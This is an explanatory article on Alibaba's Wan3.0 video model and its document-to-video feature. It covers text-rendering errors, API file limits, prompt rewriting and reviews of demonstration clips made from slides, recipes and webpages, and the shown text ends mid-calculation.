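# Making videos from slides, spreadsheets and webpages with Alibaba's Wan3.0

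## What Wan3.0 is and what it means to give it a document

Wan3.0 is a video generation model from Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company. It produces short clips with sound from a written description, and it also accepts an office file or a link to a webpage as source material. The Japanese news site Gigazine ran a headline about using it to turn product-planning slides into a promotional video. For a company doing this, the video has to look good and also show the product's name, price and battery life as they appear in the slides.

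Alibaba opened Wan3.0 for public testing on 6 August 2026, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai (*阿里视频大模型Wan3.0开启公测*, 2026), and released it generally on 24 August (Yicai, *阿里视频生成模型Wan3.0正式上线*, 2026). Alibaba Cloud's launch post on WeChat advertised 30-second videos made from documents, spreadsheets, slides and webpages, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle (*Alibaba Launches AI Video Generation-Model Wan3.0 With Enhanced Capabilities*). At the general release, customers still had to apply for access, and Alibaba was still rolling out the API, which lets programs send requests to the model (The Next Web, *Alibaba launches Wan3.0, its 30-second video model, days after raising $10bn*). Alibaba Cloud's technical reference, *万相3.0-视频生成API参考*, now lists API addresses in Beijing, Singapore, Tokyo, Frankfurt and Virginia. Businesses reach the model mainly through Model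 Studio (Bailian in Chinese), Alibaba Cloud's service for using its models.

### From a prompt to moving pictures

Alibaba's documentation for Wan3.0 covers inputs and settings but doesn't describe the underlying neural network. The fullest account of how the Wan family works is *Wan* (2025), a technical report on Wan2.1 by Alibaba's Wan team. Wan3.0 may differ from Wan2.1 in any detail, but the general method in the report was already the mainstream one in 2025, and it explains much of why on-screen text is hard to generate.

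The process starts with the prompt, a written instruction describing the video to make. A text encoder converts the prompt into a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by a list of numbers that the rest of the system can use to interpret the text. In Wan2.1, the encoder is a language network called umT5, and the sequence is 512 tokens long.

The picture side starts from random noise. To save computing, the model works on a compressed version of the video and produces the pixels only at the end. A five-second clip of the kind the Wan team trained on has 81 frames of 1280 by 720 pixels, or about 224 million colour values. The compressed version is a grid of 21 by 90 by 160 cells with 16 numbers in each, or about 4.8 million numbers. Each cell covers a square of 8 by 8 pixels, usually across four frames.

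During training, the Wan team took the compressed form of a real video, x₁, and mixed it with noise, x₀, in varying proportions:

xₜ = t·x₁ + (1 − t)·x₀, with t between 0 and 1

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the real video. The network receives the mixture, the value of t and the encoded caption, and predicts the difference x₁ − x₀, which is the direction from the noise to the video. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared distance between its prediction and the true difference.

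The system starts a new clip from noise and a prompt, with no real video as a target. The network predicts a direction, the system moves the numbers a short way in that direction, and the network predicts again from the new position. Wan2.1 typically took around 50 of these steps. The network uses the encoded prompt at every step, so the noise gradually becomes a video that fits the text. A decoder then expands the compressed result into full frames.

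### Why letters and digits go wrong

A video model of this type outputs colour values without using a font at any step. A presentation file stores the characters in "1.7 litres", and the software draws each one from a fixed outline, so a 7 comes out as a 7 every time. The video model's 7 is an arrangement of dark pixels that resembles the 7s in its training pictures. The model has to produce that arrangement from scratch, in the right place, and keep it steady from frame to frame. A 30-second clip has 900 frames at Wan3.0's rate of 30 frames per second.

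Small text suffers most, and the design of Wan2.1 helps explain why. The network processes the compressed video in patches that correspond to 16 by 16 pixels, so a digit in a chart label can fit inside a single patch. Training also averages errors over the whole clip, regardless of what they do to the meaning, and a stroke that turns a 3 into an 8 changes very few values. Viewers would not notice a similar error in grass.

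To teach the model to render text, the Wan team generated hundreds of millions of images of Chinese characters on plain white backgrounds and collected real images that contain writing. Character-recognition software extracted the text from the real images, and a language model, Qwen2-VL, wrote it into their captions so that the network could connect the words in a caption with shapes in the picture. The team presented Wan as the first video model able to generate both Chinese and English text. However, the team's general filter for training data discarded images and videos with too much text, and a slide or a spreadsheet is mostly text. Whether Alibaba still filters this way for Wan3.0 is unknown.

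At the public test, Wan3.0 still had room to improve on the accuracy of on-screen text and on sound quality, according to Yicai.

### What a document adds

Alibaba Cloud's *Video generation prompt guide* defines a prompt as a description of the video's visual content and motion. A user can add reference material, meaning an image, video or audio clip that the output should resemble. For instance, a photograph determines how a handbag looks, and a recording determines how a voice sounds.

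Document input is an office file, PDF, text file or webpage link that the user supplies as source material. Alibaba Cloud's developer guide, *Wan3.0 Video Generation*, counts documents among the reference materials, but their role is to supply information rather than a visual style. For example, a user making a promotional video from slides wants it to convey the product's features, the argument for buying it and the numbers, not to look like the slides. In one of the guide's examples, the user asks for an animated film for first-graders about Wang Wei and supplies a link to an encyclopedia article about him. The prompt is a single sentence, so nearly every fact in the film has to come from the article or from what the model learned in training.

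Alibaba describes this step only briefly. The guide says the model will "parse" the content, and the API reference says it automatically understands the file. The document must be condensed at some point. A long report would not have fit within the 512-token limit of Wan2.1's text encoder, and even with a larger encoder, the content would have to fit into a clip of at most half a minute.

Before a video is generated, a language model usually expands the user's prompt. This step, called prompt rewriting, is used because people type a few words, while the captions in the training data are long and detailed. *Wan* includes an example in which a user asks for a camera following a motorboat that chases dolphins, and the rewritten prompt adds a driver with a life jacket and a safety helmet, a bright blue sky and a few white clouds. Wan3.0 rewrites prompts by default. Alibaba Cloud recommends rewriting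 chiefly for short prompts, where it says the results improve markedly but take longer to generate.

The Wan team instructed its rewriting model to add detail without changing the meaning of the prompt. That rule works for the dolphin prompt, where adding a helmet does no harm. But when the source is a quarterly report, adding a plausible percentage that appears nowhere in the file reduces source fidelity, even if it suits the scene. Source fidelity is the degree to which the facts, figures and names in the video agree with the document.

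### Reading errors and drawing errors

A clip made from a document can therefore contain reading errors, where the model misread the document, and drawing errors, where it read the content correctly but showed it wrongly on screen.

Suppose a manufacturer uploads slides about a new electric kettle, and one slide compares last year's kettle, which holds 1.5 litres, with the new one, which holds 1.7. If the video shows the new kettle beside a perfectly lettered "1.5 litres", Wan3.0 has made a reading error by picking up the wrong figure. If it picked up the right figure but the label comes out as "1.7 litrse", it has made a drawing error.

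The garbled label is less dangerous than the clean "1.5 litres", because anyone watching the clip can see that something is wrong with it, while only someone with the slides open would notice the incorrect number. Drawing errors can also be hard to spot if a badly formed digit looks like a different digit. A viewer who sees "1.1 litres" can't tell directly whether the model misread the slide or drew a 7 without its bar.

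When a video shows a wrong figure, the soundtrack and other clips can suggest, but not prove, whether Wan3.0 misread the document or drew the figure wrongly. Wan3.0 generates speech along with the picture, so if the document gives a capacity of 1.7 litres and the narrator says 1.7 while the label shows 1.1, it probably read the figure correctly but drew it wrongly. The same wrong figure in several clips from the same file suggests a misreading, while errors that change from one clip to the next suggest a problem with the drawing.

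The two kinds of error also need different tests. If the prompt already spells out every figure, the model has little to read, so a correct clip is evidence that it can draw the figures but almost no evidence that it can read them from a document. To test reading, the user has to leave the facts in the document and check which ones appear in the clip. The errors also need different fixes, since better lettering would not correct a kettle shown with last year's capacity, and better reading of the slides would not fix a misshapen digit.

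### What changed from Wan2.7-Video

The previous model in the series was Wan2.7-Video. Its launch announcement, Alibaba Cloud's *Alibaba Unveils Wan2.7-Video to Elevate Creators from Executors to Directors*, can be compared with the Wan3.0 guide.

| | Wan2.7-Video | Wan3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a clip | 2 to 15 seconds | 2 to 30 seconds |
| Inputs | Text, images, video, audio | The same, plus one document or one webpage |
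| Structure | Four models: text-to-video, image-to-video, reference-to-video, editing | One model for all these tasks |
| Resolution | 720p, 1080p | 480p, 720p, 1080p |

Wan3.0 also has smart duration, a setting that lets the model choose the length of the clip.

The extra 15 seconds matter more for clips made from documents than they might for other clips. In one sample prompt, Alibaba Cloud asks for a narrator who speaks about 2.5 words per second, which allows about 37 words in a 15-second clip and 75 in a 30-second one. The guide also suggests shots of four to six seconds, which gives five to seven shots in the longest clip. Thirty seconds is enough for a product's main selling points but far too short for a twenty-slide deck, so the model has to leave out most of such a deck.

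Such omissions are unavoidable, and they are reading errors only when they change the meaning, as when "from 49 euros" becomes "49 euros" or a forecast loses the word "forecast". Qualifying words like these are always at risk of being cut in a format this short.

### Are the weights open?

Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model independently and study its inner workings. Alibaba built much of its reputation in video generation by releasing its models' weights for free. It announced the free release of four Wan2.1 models in February 2025 (Alibaba, 2025). In July, Alibaba Cloud released Wan2.2 on the download sites Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope. By then, the company counted more than 5.4 million downloads for the series.

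Companies that resell access to Wan3.0 disagree about whether it is open. Scenario advertises it as an open-weight model under the Apache 2.0 licence, free for commercial use and with no per-clip charges. Morphic describes it as closed, available only through the API and not on any of the three download sites.

Alibaba's own pages support Morphic. The developer guide, in the version online on 20 November 2026, explains how to call the model through the API, which requires an account with money in it. Neither the guide nor the API reference offers a download. The lack of a download is only indirect evidence, but Alibaba heavily publicized its earlier open releases, and press coverage agrees. Both The Next Web and eWeek's *Alibaba’s Wan3.0 Generates 30-Second AI Videos From Documents* (2026) reported that the weights were closed and called this a departure from the company's earlier practice.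 As of early December 2026, the weights are closed, and Scenario's description is best explained as a carry-over from the older models.

Wan3.0's weights are closed, so outside researchers cannot stop the model partway and inspect what it took from a file before it began generating the video. This makes it harder to trace where a wrong figure came from, because they have only the document and the finished clip to work from.

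## Alibaba's documentation: accepted files and the path from file to video

Because Wan3.0's weights are closed, most of what outsiders know about its document input comes from Alibaba Cloud's developer documentation. The documentation specifies exactly which files the service accepts and how to send them, but includes very little about what happens to a file afterward.

### Accepted files and links

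Alibaba Cloud's API reference lists twelve file types:

- Word (docx, doc), Excel (xlsx, xls) and PowerPoint (pptx, ppt)
- Apple's Pages, Numbers and Keynote (pages, numbers, key)
- PDF, plain text (txt) and Markdown (md), a text format that marks headings and lists with simple symbols

A request can contain one file or one link to a webpage, but not both. The file can be up to 100 MB and 50 pages long.

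The service checks the number of pages in PDF, Word, PowerPoint, Keynote and Pages files, but not in spreadsheets, plain text or Markdown, so it accepts a workbook with 50,000 rows if the file is under 100 MB. Alibaba Cloud doesn't say how much content the model can take in, so it is unknown whether the model reads all 50,000 rows. A file that exceeds the page or size limit fails before generation starts, according to *Document and web inputs with Wan 3.0*, a guide from Runware, a company that resells access to the model.

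The three published lists of accepted file types differ slightly. Alibaba Cloud's English-language developer guide omits the three Apple formats, while Runware's list includes them but omits PDF and plain text. Only Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Markdown files appear on all three lists, so a company with a Keynote presentation is safest exporting it to PowerPoint first.

Developers send a public or temporary web address from which Alibaba's servers fetch the document. For images, Alibaba Cloud also lets developers put the encoded picture directly into the request, but it lists no such option for documents. A company that wants a video from an unpublished price list therefore has to place the file somewhere Alibaba can reach, at least briefly.

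A linked webpage must be open to everyone without a login. For pages behind a paywall or company login, *How To Use Wan 3* (2026), a guide from fal, another reseller, recommends exporting the page and sending it as a file. Runware notes that the model reads a page as it is at the time of the request. The same link can therefore produce a video with different facts a month later, so anyone who wants to check a clip against its source needs a saved copy of the page.

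### Combining a document with other material

A request can include a document alongside reference material, which is limited to ten images, five video clips and five audio clips. The video clips can total at most 15 seconds, as can the audio clips. The developer guide sets an overall maximum of 20 items, including documents, so by that count a full set of reference material leaves no room for a document.

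The input and output videos together can't exceed 30 seconds, so 10 seconds of reference video leaves at most 20 seconds for the new clip.

The kettle manufacturer from the earlier example would benefit from combining slides for the facts with photographs for the look of the product. In the prompt, the user refers to the photographs as "Image 1", "Image 2" and so on.

Alibaba Cloud doesn't allow a request to combine a document with a fixed first or last frame, and the API rejects such requests with an error message. A fixed frame is a picture the user supplies, which the model reproduces pixel for pixel as the opening or closing frame. It would be the obvious way to end a product video on the correct price, since the lettering would come from the company's own artwork. A company that wants guaranteed text on a closing card can still add the card afterwards in editing software.

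### One request from start to finish

Suppose the manufacturer wants a 20-second clip from its slides. Its program sends a request to one of Alibaba Cloud's regional addresses and names the model, either the standard version or a faster one called Prime. The address, model and access key must belong to the same region, or the call fails. The request also lists the media, in this case a single entry with the type "file" and the web address of the slides.

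The next step is the prompt, which can be in Chinese or English. The service cuts off anything past 20,000 characters. EvoLink's *Wan3.0 Complete Parameter Guide*, also from a reseller, states that this happens without an error message, so users may not notice that an instruction at the end of a very long prompt was cut.

Alibaba Cloud requires at least a prompt or media, so a user can submit slides without instructions. fal advises against this because the model then has to generate its own brief.

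The remaining settings have defaults. Resellers offer the model through their own interfaces. The table's last column shows where fal's *Wan 3.0*, Scenario's *Wan 3.0* (2026) and EvoLink's guide differ from Alibaba Cloud.

| Setting | Options at Alibaba Cloud | Default | Differences at resellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt length | Up to 20,000 characters | – | Scenario: up to 5,000 |
| Prompt rewriting | On or off | On | – |
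| Resolution | 480p, 720p, 1080p | 1080p | Scenario and EvoLink: default is 720p |
| Aspect ratio | 16:9, 4:3, 1:1, 3:4, 9:16 or adaptive | Adaptive | – |
| Length | 2 to 30 whole seconds, or −1 for smart duration | 5 seconds | fal: an empty value instead of −1 |
| Sound | On or off | On | – |

With the adaptive aspect ratio, the model chooses the shape of the picture based on the media and the prompt. A developer can also set a seed, a number that helps reproduce a result, and switch on a watermark.

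Because prompt rewriting is on by default, the video model normally works from a different text than the one the user typed. The *Wan 3 Prompt Guide* from Segmind, another reseller, illustrates the effect with a single pair of clips, both made from the prompt "A chef making ramen" with the same seed. With rewriting off, the clip looked like stock footage from a food advertisement. With rewriting on, it was set in a modern ramen shop and the chef wore a black cap, black gloves and a face mask, none of which the prompt mentioned.

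Segmind recommends switching prompt rewriting off for carefully written prompts of more than about 60 words. fal estimates that this saves 20 to 60 seconds but warns that it is likely to reduce quality. The choice is harder for clips made from documents, because a user who has copied exact figures into a long prompt doesn't want a language model to paraphrase them, but Alibaba Cloud doesn't explain whether switching rewriting off changes how the model uses the file.

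Alibaba Cloud also offers a downloadable add-on that lets an AI chat assistant improve a prompt before the user submits it. The user can read the improved prompt and correct any wrong figures before generating the video.

Generation takes minutes, so the service immediately returns a task number and the status "pending" instead of keeping the connection open. The program then checks the status at intervals, which is called polling. Alibaba Cloud suggests checking every 15 seconds. The status changes to "running" and finally to "succeeded" or "failed".

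Alibaba Cloud says generating a video usually takes one to five minutes. But in the sample reply in its API reference, dated 6 August, a five-second clip finished almost 12 minutes after it was submitted. Segmind's four five-second clips took 232 seconds on average, and a ten-second clip took 284 seconds. All of these clips came from text prompts, and a document could add to the wait because the model has to read it first.

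A successful reply contains a link to the finished video. The link and the task number both expire after 24 hours, so the manufacturer has to save the video before then.

The reply also includes the user's original prompt, but not the rewritten prompt or any record of what the model took from the slides. If the clip shows "1.5 litres", the manufacturer can't look up where the number came from. fal may partly solve this, since its replies can include the prompt the model actually used. If that prompt already contained "1.5 litres", the mistake would have happened before video generation began. But fal doesn't specify whether the prompt it returns includes facts from a document.

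### Fifty pages in thirty seconds

A 50-page file is far too long for the clip that the model can make from it:

30 seconds ÷ 50 pages = 0.6 seconds per page

That is 18 frames per page, or three at the default length of five seconds. Nobody can read a page that quickly, so the model must select what to include.

The longest clip lasts 30 seconds, which leaves room for seven shots of four seconds, the shortest length Alibaba Cloud suggests. If each shot covered one page of a 50-page file, 43 pages would not appear. At 400 words per page, the file would contain 20,000 words, and the narrator has time for about 75. Wan3.0 must be selective even with much shorter files, since a ten-slide presentation would get only three seconds per slide.

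Smart duration doesn't solve this, because the video still can't exceed 30 seconds. With the length set to −1, the model sets the duration based on the prompt and the attached media. This could be more useful for a one-page product sheet, where the user may not know whether the content needs 8 seconds or 18. Alibaba Cloud doesn't explain how a document's length affects the video's length. fal considers smart duration best suited to prompts with a single action, but most business documents make several points. The user also can't know the price in advance, so EvoLink reserves credit for the full 30 seconds and refunds the unused part.

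Users can do much of the selection themselves. Runware recommends trimming long documents and naming three or four specific moments to show, which it finds more reliable than asking for a summary. fal suggests naming which figures and sections to include and which to leave out. This advice is sensible for anyone who needs a usable clip, but following it makes the clip a weaker test of how well Wan3.0 reads slides.

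According to Runware, the model also uses headings, lists and section breaks to organise the video, so a well-structured document works better than unbroken prose. This is plausible, but Runware doesn't compare clips made from the same text with and without headings.

### What happens to the file

Alibaba Cloud doesn't document how Wan3.0 extracts information from a file, or whether it uses the file's pictures, charts and formulas. Software can read an office document in two main ways, and each leads to different errors.

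One way to read a file is to extract its text. This keeps the characters exactly as the author typed them but loses photographs and much of the layout. The other way is to turn each page into an image and give it to a model that can interpret images. The model can then see photographs and charts, but it has to recognise every digit by its shape and can misread small ones.

For several common kinds of content, the method makes a large difference:

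- **Charts.** If a slide contains a bar chart saved as a picture, text extraction misses every value in it. A chart made in PowerPoint usually has its data table stored in the file, but the software has to look for it there.
- **Formulas.** An Excel cell with a formula normally stores both the formula and the last calculated result. Software that picks up the formula gets "=B7*1.2" where a person sees a price.
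- **Scans.** A scanned PDF may contain no text at all, only pictures of pages.
- **Hidden content.** Text extraction can pick up speaker notes or hidden slides. A price that the company abandoned months ago could end up in the video.

The public hints on this are weak. Runware says the model reads a webpage's text and structure, and doesn't mention the page's images. The page limit would make sense if the system turns pages into images, because each page would then take extra computing. Alibaba Cloud exempts spreadsheets and text files from the limit, but their lack of fixed pages is enough to explain that.

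Segmind lists six formulas from Alibaba's prompt guide, for purposes such as sound, sequences of shots and reference material, but none of them has a place for a document. The developer guide also points to a prompt guide specifically for Wan3.0. Neither the developer guide nor the API reference mentions a technical report on the model.

Until Alibaba explains more, the cautious approach is to write every important fact as visible text, replace formulas with plain values and supply product photographs separately as reference images.

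### Two possible designs

Alibaba could have built document input in two quite different ways.

In a prompt-writing design, a language model reads the file, selects the important details and writes a detailed prompt. The video model never receives the file, so a detail such as the kettle's 1.7-litre capacity reaches it only if the language model includes it in the prompt.

In a direct design, the system converts the file into numbers that the video network uses at every step, as Wan2.1 does with the encoded prompt. The network could then take in the layout of a slide or the look of a photograph without a written description.

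Mistakes are easier to trace in a prompt-writing system than in a direct one, because it produces a text between the document and the video that people can inspect. If that text contains the wrong capacity, the language model misread the document. If the text is right but the label in the video is wrong, the video model drew the label incorrectly.

Alibaba has not disclosed which design Wan3.0 uses, but its documentation and resellers' guides suggest, on balance, that it is prompt writing.

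Wan models already work with a language model that writes prompts. In its published code for Wan2.2, Alibaba instructs this language model to act as a film director and add details such as lighting, colour tone and camera angle to the user's prompt. The text of a document could also go into this step without any change to the video network.

The resellers' "thinking mode" is a stronger hint. This optional setting makes the model reason about a request before generating the video, and Segmind describes it as a slower planning pass. fal requires it for documents and webpages because, it says, the model has to read and interpret them before it can turn them into a shot. Scenario switches it on automatically for both, though it had not tested either kind of input when it published its guide. Reasoning about text before generating any images is typical of a language model, but the resellers don't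 say whether the video network receives the result as a written prompt or in some other form.

fal's settings also suggest that reading a document is separate from ordinary prompt rewriting. It requires thinking mode for documents but doesn't require rewriting, so the model can presumably read the file even when rewriting is off.

The limits of older models are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Wan2.2 had the same 512-token limit as Wan2.1, according to *Mixture of Video Experts*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. But Wan3.0 accepts prompts of 20,000 characters, or roughly 5,000 tokens of English. Either its text encoder can handle far more text than before, or a language model shortens long prompts first.

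Alibaba Cloud presents Wan3.0 as one model for everything, and developers put documents in the same list as reference images. This is only weak evidence for the direct design, because several programs can work behind a single API. Alibaba Cloud itself says the model routes each request automatically based on the media type and the prompt's intent.

The service could also combine these methods by having a language model write the prompt and passing along pictures from the slides as reference images. Wan3.0 already accepts both together, so this would need little new engineering.

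A user could test part of this without access to the weights by including in the slides a photograph of a kettle with an intricate, unusual pattern that no text in the file describes. If several clips reproduced the pattern closely, the photograph itself must have reached the video model. A rough resemblance would be inconclusive, because a language model could have added a description of the photograph to the prompt.

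## Demonstrations and tests with slides, written documents and webpages

Alibaba doesn't explain how Wan3.0 reads a file, so the best evidence comes from finished clips. A clip can be correct even if the model didn't read the file, because the facts may have been in the prompt or in its training data, as those about the first Moon landing surely were. The best test uses a document about something unfamiliar to the model, such as a new product, and a prompt that leaves out the details.

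### The smart-glasses deck

Alibaba Cloud's example with slides comes close to that. It pairs a PowerPoint file for smart glasses, glass.pptx, with a prompt of about 250 words for an advertisement. The prompt sets a minimalist, futuristic style in black, silver-grey and ice blue, with electronic music, and then lays out a sequence:

1. The glasses emerge from darkness.
2. The camera passes close over the lenses, nose pads, hinges and materials.
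3. The glasses rotate in midair while graphics display their "core parameter information".
4. The parts come together into the complete product.
5. A young model wears the glasses, and the camera shows them from the front, the side and diagonally behind.
6. The glasses float against a plain background as the camera moves in on the brand logo and slogan.

In the prompt, Alibaba Cloud gives no figures and doesn't name the parameters, describe the logo or quote the slogan. For the third step, the model has to find the parameters in the slides, decide which ones are "core" and draw them. If the clip shows the same weight as the slides, that figure almost certainly came from them.

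Alibaba Cloud's smart-glasses prompt includes some details that therefore can't test whether Wan3.0 read the source. For instance, the prompt mentions metal and composite materials, so a metallic frame in the clip could come from the prompt alone.

The sample code for this example makes the test harder than necessary. It requests a 10-second clip, which leaves less than two seconds for each of the six steps. It also requests 480p, the lowest resolution. A label one-twentieth of the picture's height is 24 pixels tall at 480p and 54 at 1080p. Raising both settings would make the figures easier to check.

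Yicai cited the example in its launch coverage, reporting that Wan3.0 turns a slide deck about smart glasses and a prompt into a complete promotional film. Yicai didn't compare the film with the slides.

### An outside test with an eight-page deck

Atlas Cloud's *Wan 3.0 Document to Video* summarises a test that does include such a comparison. AI-Driven Lab, an outside tester, gave Wan3.0 an eight-page product deck for a pair of glasses. The clip correctly showed 45 g, 12 hours and 55 degrees, presumably the glasses' weight, battery life and field of view. The closing slogan had no wrong characters.

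Atlas Cloud sells access to video models, including competitors of Wan3.0. It couldn't offer Wan3.0's document input when it published the article, which recommends a substitute that runs on Atlas Cloud's platform. Atlas Cloud therefore had a commercial reason to stress Wan3.0's weaknesses, which makes its favourable report on the figures somewhat more credible.

However, the summary leaves out whose deck AI-Driven Lab used and whether the prompt contained the figures. The deck may well have been Alibaba's, because both decks are for glasses, both films ended or were meant to end on a slogan, and the web address of glass.pptx contains the date 6 August, the day the public test opened. If AI-Driven Lab used Alibaba's deck and prompt, the three figures must have come from the slides, and this would be the best public evidence that Wan3.0 can read a presentation. If the tester typed the figures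 into the prompt, the result shows only that the model can draw them.

Even in the better case, three correct figures say little about reliability. Suppose the model gets each figure right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.73

A model that gets one figure in ten wrong would still produce a clean clip like this about three times out of four.

The summary also doesn't list the facts from the deck that the clip left out. If the slide gave the battery life as "up to 12 hours", showing "12 hours" in the clip would be a reading error even if the text were drawn perfectly.

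According to Atlas Cloud, the model used the deck as material for a cinematic advertisement instead of paging through the slides. Atlas Cloud's explanation is that the longest permitted file would get only 0.6 seconds per page. But eight pages in a 30-second clip would get 3.75 seconds each, close to the four-second minimum that Alibaba Cloud suggests for a shot. The prompt is a more likely explanation, at least if AI-Driven Lab used Alibaba's, which asks for an advertisement.

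A second article from Atlas Cloud contradicts the first. According to the second article, slide titles map directly to cuts between shots, and bullet points determine the camera movement and pacing. Alibaba has published nothing to support such a detailed account, so resellers' explanations of how the model works internally deserve little weight.

### When the product changes shape

In AI-Driven Lab's clip, the glasses had thick frames at first, then no rims, then a third shape. At most one of these can match the real product. For a company advertising glasses, this is as serious as a wrong figure and harder to fix, because an editor can cover a bad label with a new one but has to cut a shot of the wrong glasses.

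The phrase "smart glasses" fits thousands of designs, so words alone don't determine the shape. Within a continuous shot, the glasses can't change much without visibly morphing. They can change more easily at a cut, and a new camera angle means the video model has to invent parts it hasn't shown before. Alibaba's prompt includes close-ups, floating parts and three views of a person wearing the glasses, so the design has many chances to change.

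The changes are also weak evidence that the pictures in the deck didn't guide the video. A product deck normally contains photographs of the product, which should have given the video model a fixed shape to follow if it received them. But the model could have received the photographs and failed to follow them.

Alibaba Cloud recommends using reference images of an object to keep its appearance consistent, so the documented remedy is to attach product photographs alongside the deck. For the glasses, photographs from the front, the side and diagonally behind would cover the angles in the prompt, which could then refer to "the glasses in Image 1".

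Picsart, which also sells access to Wan3.0, recommends ending the prompt with a list of what must stay the same, such as the product's shape, its colour and the angle of the light. It warns that a reference image preserves only the features that the user names.

Neither company shows the same deck with and without photographs, and Alibaba Cloud's smart-glasses example has no photographs attached. The Chinese technology outlet APPSO tried Wan3.0 on the first day of public testing and reported in *Wan 3.0 有了自己的镜头美学* (2026) that characters, props, sound, spatial relationships and style all remained stable when it used reference material. Yicai's launch article lists the same five things in the same order, so APPSO's assessment may come from Alibaba's publicity.

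The released model may also keep products more consistent than the version AI-Driven Lab tested. Atlas Cloud checked the prices in its article on 20 August, four days before the general release, so the clip probably came from the public test. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 said in its report on the release, *阿里云视频生成模型Wan3.0正式上线，单次可生成30秒视频* (2026), that consistency between shots had continued to improve since testing began, but it gave no measurements.

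### A poet, a physics lesson and a skincare film

Alibaba's prompt for a film for first-graders about the poet Wang Wei is a single sentence. It relies even more on its source, an article in the Chinese online encyclopedia Baidu Baike, than the smart-glasses prompt does. The resulting cartoon lasts 25.03 seconds.

Atlas Cloud found that the drawing style stayed consistent throughout, but the character's details changed. At 3 seconds, Wang Wei wears a black cap against a white background. At 22 seconds, his cap is pale blue and he is standing inside a classical scroll painting. Children will hardly mind, but this is the same kind of change that affected the glasses.

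The review doesn't cover whether the cartoon gets Wang Wei's life right. Even if it does, the facts may not have come from the article, because he is one of China's most famous poets and a language model trained on Chinese text would have learned the main facts about him. A better test would be to save the article as a file, change one harmless detail, such as the name of a town, and ask for a video that mentions it. The changed name would have come from the file, while the real name would probably have come from the model's training.

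Alibaba's demonstration with a webpage about quantum mechanics has the same weakness, since textbooks and websites cover the subject thoroughly. Asked for a fun explainer, Wan3.0 produced a video of a presenter with captions. The video ran for the full length available. Atlas Cloud measured it at 30.02 seconds but didn't assess the physics.

The quantum mechanics clip shows that document input can produce something other than a cinematic advertisement. Its format resembles the output of older document-to-video tools. In Atlas Cloud's comparison, Kapwing places a document's text on a timeline, Pictory cuts stock footage to a script, and Powtoon uses animated templates. These tools can draw captions from a font, so they avoid the misshapen digits of a video model. A company that only needs narrated slides with exact figures may do better with one of them.

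Alibaba's skincare demonstration turned a proposal document into a 30.04-second brand film with a lead actress and a story set in morning light. Atlas Cloud considers it the most attractive of Alibaba's document demonstrations and the hardest to verify, because viewers can't see the proposal. The film shows how good the pictures can look, but not how closely it follows the proposal.

### Runware's recipes and webpages

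Runware, the reseller whose guide includes advice on preparing files, published five examples, two made from recipes in Markdown files and three from webpages. It included the prompts and sources, so the examples are easier to check than the skincare film. Checking them shows that the prompts contributed more to the videos than the sources did.

The recipe for beef tacos lists eight ingredients: ground beef, cumin, smoked paprika, garlic powder, chili powder, salt, black pepper and water. Runware says Wan3.0 took the spices from the recipe and followed its steps in order. But the prompt also names all eight ingredients and describes the steps in the same order, so the model could have made the clip without the file.

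The other four examples follow the same pattern. Every detail in the last column of this table also appears in Runware's prompt.

| Source | Length | Details that Runware credits to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Beef taco recipe | 15 seconds | Six seasonings, three steps in order |
| Gin and tonic recipe | 12 seconds | Raspberries, thyme, gin, lime, St Germaine liqueur, tonic |
| Official Eiffel Tower page | 12 seconds | Iron lattice, Champ de Mars, evening light show |
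| NASA page on Apollo 11 | 15 seconds | Rocket launch, spacecraft in orbit, astronaut stepping onto the Moon |
| UNESCO page on Washoku, traditional Japanese food culture | 12 seconds | Sushi chef preparing nigiri and a maki roll |

In the first step of the taco recipe, the cook heats oil in the skillet before adding the beef, one visible detail that the prompt lacks. Oil in the pan would be a small sign that the model had read the file, though many cooking videos begin that way. Runware doesn't mention whether the clip shows any.

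The gin and tonic recipe differs more usefully from its prompt. The recipe has the cook strain out the crushed raspberries, while the prompt describes tonic fizzing over raspberry pulp in the glass. A clear drink would suggest that the recipe had influenced the result, and pulp would suggest that the prompt had prevailed. Runware doesn't comment on this either.

Runware reports no test of how much the recipe contributed. It could have run the same prompt without the file, or kept the prompt general and replaced the smoked paprika in the recipe with something easy to recognise, such as whole star anise. Star anise in the pan would then have shown that the model had read the recipe.

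All five prompts also rule out speech and on-screen text, so the clips can't show whether Wan3.0 would reproduce "1/2 tsp" correctly in a caption or narration. They show that the model can illustrate detailed instructions, which is useful for a cooking video but is little evidence of whether it can read a price list.

Picsart's sample prompts rely much more on the source. In one, the user tells the model to "pull every number and label verbatim from the deck and invent nothing". In another, the user asks for the camera to move in on the feature with the longest description in a product's specification sheet. Anyone could check the second clip by comparing the lengths of the descriptions. Both prompts would be good reading tests, but Picsart doesn't report how the clips turned out.

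### Preparing a source document

The trials support some of the resellers' advice better than other parts.

Clear headings and lists are sensible, but Runware's recipes don't prove that they help. The recipes have headings and numbered steps, and the clips reportedly follow them, but the prompts give the same order, so the clips may be following the prompts instead. Headings take little effort to add and make it easier for a person to compare the finished clip with the file.

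The advice to name three or four points has better support, mainly from arithmetic. Four points in a 30-second clip get 7.5 seconds each. Runware's Eiffel Tower clip fits three shots into 12 seconds, or four seconds per shot. The default length of five seconds leaves time for only one point. Runware doesn't say how many clips its recommendation is based on.

Uploading a file also fixes the version of the source, whereas a linked page can change. For a clip with prices or technical data, the safest method is to save the page as a file, upload it and keep a copy with the finished video. Runware prefers links for videos that a company regularly regenerates to match a changing product page.

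When a video needs both a file and a webpage, Runware suggests making two clips and editing them together, or converting one source into the other's format. Copying the relevant webpage text into the document is simpler and leaves the user with one source to check.

The most difficult choice is whether to repeat figures from the source in the prompt, because Picsart's advice conflicts for a figure such as a price. To fix garbled words, Picsart recommends typing the exact text into the prompt. To fix wrong facts, it recommends leaving the facts in the source and telling the model to copy them.

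If a company intends to publish the clip, it makes more sense to copy the few essential numbers into the prompt, so that the model has less to find in the document. Atlas Cloud also recommends putting every number in quotation marks. The model can still draw the numbers incorrectly.

### Selected clips and repeatable tests

Companies choose which demonstrations to publish, and neither Alibaba nor Runware reports how many attempts its clips took. Suppose Wan3.0 gets everything right in only one clip out of five. If a company makes ten clips, the chance that at least one is flawless is:

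1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89

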